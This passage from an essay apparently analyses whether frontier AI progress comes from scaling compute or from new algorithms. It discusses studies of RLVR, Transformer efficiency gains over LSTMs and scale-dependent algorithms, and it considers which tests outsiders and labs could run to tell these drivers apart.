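This is good evidence that scaling drove progress at the frontier in the pretraining era, but weak evidence about RLVR. Mertens and colleagues calculated compute from the number of parameters and training tokens, which leaves out the compute used to generate attempts in reinforcement learning. Also, the main change in GPT-4.5 was a much larger pretraining run.

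METR's estimate that AI assistance caused 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration raises the same problem of order. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments, which is separate from the compute used to train the final models. Counting this experimental compute separately cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%.

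Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. But if Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, one could reasonably credit AI with the effect of the compute too. The right share depends on whether one asks what would happen without the AI or without the extra compute.

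Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, used a grid much like the invented one above. They combined seven model recipes with seven public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. Better data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and better model recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Summing separate effects for recipe and data explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, so they conclude that the two hardly interact.

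Their efficiency figures suggest more overlap than that. The two gains multiply to about 44-fold, but changing both together improved efficiency by 57% a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. Gains in score can add up even when gains in efficiency don't multiply. Patel and Han also caution that their models were extremely small, that filtering data may help large models less, and that the main value of better model recipes may have been to make huge training runs possible.

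### Ideas that pay off at scale

Gundlach and colleagues investigated an earlier estimate that pretraining had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They began with ablations on a network of 3.6 million parameters, changing one component at a time. Most changes, such as a better optimiser or a new way to encode word positions, improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the move to a new network design, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the older design, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. In this case the changes overlapped instead of reinforcing each other, so combining the ablation results would have overstated their total effect.

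The researchers then trained two designs at a range of sizes. One was the LSTM, an older design that processes text in sequence, and the other was the Transformer, which underlies today's language models. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. To reach a lower one it needed 29 times as much, because the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the gap to the budgets of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, and got about 77. For the budgets of 2023, they estimated these gains over the LSTM:

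| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352-fold |
| Training smaller models on more data for the same compute | 3.7-fold |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The first two rows account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both gains increase with compute. At a budget of 10¹⁶ operations, all the progress together might amount to only a 20-fold gain.

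The total is very uncertain. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even when the curves still match the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations. An abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives 6,930 for the same period. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI objects that an earlier version of *On the Origin* extrapolated across five orders of magnitude of compute, and adds that better data may explain much of the measured progress instead. The direction of the result is more certain, because the gap between the designs widened within the range the researchers tested.

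This finding makes it harder to separate the effects of scaling from those of new ideas. The Transformer was a new idea in 2017, but most of its value came later, as budgets grew. Someone who compares each year's models with an LSTM would therefore see rapid algorithmic progress even if nobody had another good idea. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. A series of ever-larger models of this type appears to gain about 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but they estimate that its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at about twofold.

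*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this pattern as a formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If capability equals T × min(A, T), where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, then an A of 10 and a T of 5 give a capability of 25, and raising A to 100 changes nothing. If T rises to 20, capability reaches 400 with the better algorithms but 200 with the old ones. A lab that had already found the better algorithms would see a steep climb when it bought more compute, and both accounts would describe part of what happened. The same paper suggests that labs may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they were scaling up. With flat budgets, researchers might have found more ideas that work at small scales.

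Nobody has measured whether RLVR is scale-dependent in this sense. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls it likely, because a model needs some successes before reinforcement learning can work and small models level off at much lower performance. A clean experiment would be difficult. RLVR comes after several other training stages, each of which could affect the result, and researchers have no agreed way to measure how well its gains transfer to unfamiliar tasks, though that transfer may be its most valuable effect.

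### Which tests outsiders can run

Some of this work is cheap. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight older Nvidia chips. Outsiders with modest budgets can compare recipes on open base models, remove hard problems from public training sets and publish forecasts partway through a run. But an idea that matters only at scale may look unimportant in small experiments.

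Outsiders can also test commercial models at equal token budgets, as long as the older models remain available, and can pay experts to grade work that can't be checked automatically. They can use public scores to estimate when progress sped up. Only another rich lab can fully replicate a frontier model, and DeepSeek could attempt this in 2025 partly because the R1-Zero run cost so little.

The decisive tests of the 2026 cases require the AI labs' internal records. Only OpenAI can apply its 2025 recipe to its 2026 base model, and only Anthropic can retrain a Claude model without its hardest environments. Comparing timing requires each lab's monthly reinforcement learning compute, and testing early forecasts requires the predictions researchers made before a run finished. Labs probably have some of this evidence already. For example, Beam's developers require an ablation at several model sizes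 for every change to their pretraining recipe.

Publishing it is harder. METR had the right to disclose when Anthropic redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence, but some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing secrets. A lab could instead let an auditor publish a single ratio, such as how many times as much compute last year's recipe would need to match this year's model. A ratio of 3 would favour scaling, and a ratio of 1,000 would favour a new idea. Neither result would reveal how the new recipe works.
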